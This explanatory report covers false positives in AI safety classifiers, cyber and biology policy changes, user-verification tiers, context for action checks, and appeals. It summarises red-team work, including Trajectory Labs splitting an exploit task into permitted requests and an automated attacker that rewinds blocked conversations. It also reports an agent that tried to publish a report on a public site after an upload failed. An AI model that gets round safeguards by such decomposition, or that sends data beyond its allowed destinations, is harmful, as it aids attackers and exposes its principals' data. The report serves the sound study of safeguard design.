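The best documented case of reducing false positives comes from biology, though the same method can be used for code. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

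The classifier learns from a set of rules about what to block and allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks, the company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then used them to prepare new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. On 7 August, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing.

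Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules can't settle every case, because legitimate and harmful projects can involve the same work. In one of Anthropic's examples, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, a step that a poisoner might also want help with.

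The 85% figure measures the reduction in fallbacks, not in errors. Of every 1,000 fallbacks under the old classifier, about 150 would remain. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at least 850 of the original 1,000 were mistakes, judged by the new rules. But the reduction would also be 85% if 50 of those 850 requests were dangerous. Anthropic gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't rule that out.

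Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram also shows a narrower safety margin, which would let more harmless requests through even if the classifier hadn't improved. Without a better classifier, though, a narrower margin makes jailbreaks easier.

### Fewer cyber interventions in Fable 5.1

Anthropic changed its policy on code as well as the classifier. It allowed Opus 5, and then Fable 5.1 in September, to search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Only two months earlier, it had added a classifier to Fable 5 to stop a technique that got the model to identify software flaws. If the online shop's developer finds that a specially written username bypasses the password check, Fable 5.1 can now look for similar flaws in the rest of the repository.

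Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post for a company that sells monitoring for agents, quotes Anthropic's fuller wording, which gives the 60% as an average for Claude Code users compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

Kelly also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't the same as 60% fewer interventions. The old policy called for blocking searches for flaws in source code, so allowing them removes interventions without correcting errors. If "previous safeguards" means the July classifier, part of the drop also comes from undoing the extra flags added in July. That can't explain the whole drop, because Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

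In Anthropic's test on purely defensive conversations, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 blocked defensive searches for vulnerabilities about equally often.

#### What happened to the misses

This time, Anthropic also reported on what the classifiers miss. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in a test of prohibited and high-risk work. That is reassuring, but because the score is at its maximum, the test can't detect whether one model's safeguards are slightly weaker than another's.

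A harder test uses a language model as the attacker. It has 400 calls to get the protected model to help with a task such as encrypting a victim's files, and it can rewind the conversation whenever it is blocked. An automated check determines whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits and never obtained a complete one from the model alone. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix and a test to verify it. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but the result still shows that someone can misuse help with ordinary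 repairs.

The policy also affects what counts as a miss. An automated attacker built by the company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic doesn't count these as failures because the current policy permits both.

#### The cost that remains

Kelly gives two scores that suggest how much the safeguards still lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The gap isn't a false positive rate, because some of the blocks behind it may have been intentional.

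False positives also drive away Anthropic's customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The risk of losing customers gives Anthropic a good reason to fix mistakes, but it could also tempt a company to loosen its safeguards too far, so miss rates are worth publishing.

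Fable 5.2 followed in November, and the September figures may not apply to it. For teams whose legitimate work is affected, its product page refers them to Anthropic's verification programmes.

### Verifying the user

Verification helps when an intruder and an authorised tester send identical requests, because it shows who is asking. Clearer rules don't help in that case. Verification also gives users a better way to show they have permission than typing a claim that they do. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, such claims were associated with more refusals.

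OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Verified users could get help with tasks such as penetration testing, exploiting vulnerabilities and cryptographic research. Data theft, creating or deploying malware, and unauthorised testing remained prohibited. Teams that needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

Members of the programme, now called Daybreak, don't get access to everything at once. In September, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first and to members of the Daybreak Blue tier later.

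#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, details the entry requirements and describes three tiers. The tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
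| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

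Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals and blocks even for permitted work.

Ordinary secure development doesn't require verification. The shop's developer can fix the login page without applying, but might need Defense Access to analyse malware found on the server.

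#### How much verification can help

A rough calculation shows how verifying users could reduce false positives. Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits and 200 of them mean harm. If the company blocks everyone, it turns away 9,800 legitimate users. If it instead helps only verified users, and 60% of the legitimate users and 5% of the harmful ones pass verification, it can help 5,880 legitimate users but will also help 10 attackers. The share of harmful users falls from 2% of the whole group to about 0.2% of those verified.

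But 3,920 legitimate users and 190 attackers remain unverified. Attackers make up about 4.6% of that group, more than double the original figure. Verification therefore gives the company a reason to be even stricter with people who can't or don't want to apply. The percentages are invented, and neither company has published real ones.

Verification also establishes who the user is but not who owns the target, so an approved tester can still point the agent at a server they aren't authorised to test, by mistake or on purpose. Anthropic can check that a testing team exists, but it largely has to take the team's word that the owner has authorised each test.

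#### Who gets left out

Independent workers have the most trouble with these rules. Suppose the online shop hires a freelancer to try to break into its login page. Individuals can get only Defense Access, but penetration testing requires the Red Team tier. The freelancer could apply as a business, but a small firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a year-old registration. Work for clients then requires separate approval.

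Other exclusions are unrelated to the applicant's skill or honesty. The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* from earlier in October explains that the company considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to give up access. The company is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Location mattered more at first, as only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

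Approval can also fail for administrative reasons. On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator has to assign access to a workspace. If an organisation exceeds its limit of approved users, every workspace loses access until the organisation is back within the limit.

#### Privacy and stolen accounts

By default, members of Anthropic's programme must let the company retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. This is awkward for security teams, whose conversations may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for the programme, excluded organisations with zero-data-retention agreements. The October rules admit some of them, and Anthropic is preparing a system that runs its automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

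Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raises the concern that Fable's 30-day retention period matches the one in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government before release. Forrester therefore considers safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent concepts". The match doesn't show that the government receives anyone's conversations, but a company with sensitive code might reasonably ask whether it does.

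A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI keeps monitoring verified accounts because it accepts that some malicious users may get through its vetting and that its identity-checking supplier may make mistakes. Anthropic requires multi-factor login and allows Defense Access members to use only access keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key would be useful for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, these members will not be able to use access keys at all.

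#### Providing the result without the model

Another approach avoids judging each request. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of vulnerabilities, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers can't prompt Mythos directly, so they can't ask it to turn one of those vulnerabilities into an exploit.

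If the shop used Claude Security, it could find the flaw in its password check without proving anyone's intentions in a chat, but it would give up control over what the model does. The August version was also available only to Enterprise customers, which would rule out most small shops.

### Supplying context

Many mistaken blocks happen because the checker lacks information about the project. Auto mode's classifier, for example, now checks whether a code upload is going somewhere public, private or trusted. It can identify trusted destinations only if someone has declared which repositories and services belong to the company. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt because of its destination.

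The classifier also receives the repository's state before commands that might discard unsaved work. Anthropic added this to prevent the loss of that work, but it should also help the classifier allow a reset when there are no unsaved changes.

Project documentation can include information that no automatic check would find, such as which server is for testing. This information is weak evidence in a misuse classifier, but it can count for more in an action check, because an honest user has little reason to lie about their own servers.

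#### Evidence that context helps

The strongest evidence is the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which stating the permitted scope reduced both false blocks and misses. A real project file would probably help less than the ideal scope statements used in the experiment.

Anthropic's own evidence covers only missed attacks. With more context, auto mode's classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo Research had kept all of these attacks from Anthropic. The stricter data-sharing rules that came with the context could have increased false positives even if the context reduced them.

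Declared context takes work to maintain. A list of trusted services goes out of date when the shop changes its hosting company. The list also creates a risk, because a careless or hijacked agent can send data to any service on it with less scrutiny. Organisations can limit this risk by adding their own rules to auto mode's hard denies.

### Notices, reports and appeals

Users can't report a mistake they don't know about. When Anthropic dropped Fable 5's hidden limit, it promised a notice "every time it happens", as Willison recorded. Programs can use such notices too. The shop's nightly review script, for example, could check for refusals and save the blocked change for a person to review.

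Approved members of Anthropic's verification programme can ask for a review of a particular block. In a September 2026 email, Anthropic (2026) tells a user to check first that the approval covers the right organisation and type of work. If it does, the user can submit the details through a form for suspected false positives, and staff will review the block. Ransomware development stays blocked whatever the user's status.

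People whose applications fail can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but they can't edit or withdraw an application after submitting it.

#### Turning reports into training data

A user report is useful for training only after someone has worked out what went wrong. Suppose twenty programmers report that a classifier blocked their tests of a login page. If the policy allows those tests, reviewers can label the requests as harmless and add them to the training data, along with versions in other wordings and programming languages. If the policy prohibits the tests, the classifier was right to block them, and retraining it on those reports would make it allow prohibited requests. The company should instead either keep the rule or rewrite it, as Anthropic did for biology.

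Anthropic tells programme members that their feedback helps refine the safeguards. When describing how it trained Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, the company mentions harmful conversations, imitations of likely jailbreaks and attacks written by automated testers. Reported false positives could supply contrasting examples of harmless requests, which matter here for the same reason they matter in training the agent's own model.

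User reports are biased toward false positives, however, because attackers don't complain when a classifier lets them through. A company that learned only from complaints would gradually allow more harmful requests along with the harmless ones. Anthropic therefore also needs reports of attacks that get through, and it has invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks through the bug-reporting service HackerOne.

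Attackers can report a correct block as a mistake, so reviewers can't accept every complaint. Reports from verified users are easier to trust, but they leave out independent programmers who can't get verified. Reviewers also need a record of the conversation, which may not exist if the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement.

A company could check whether retraining has worked by keeping some reports out of the training data and testing the new classifier on them, much as Apollo kept some of its attacks from Anthropic. If the classifier allows only the requests it was trained on, it has memorised them without learning to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. The company would also need to rerun its tests on harmful requests, because a classifier that has learned to allow login tests may also allow password-guessing attacks.
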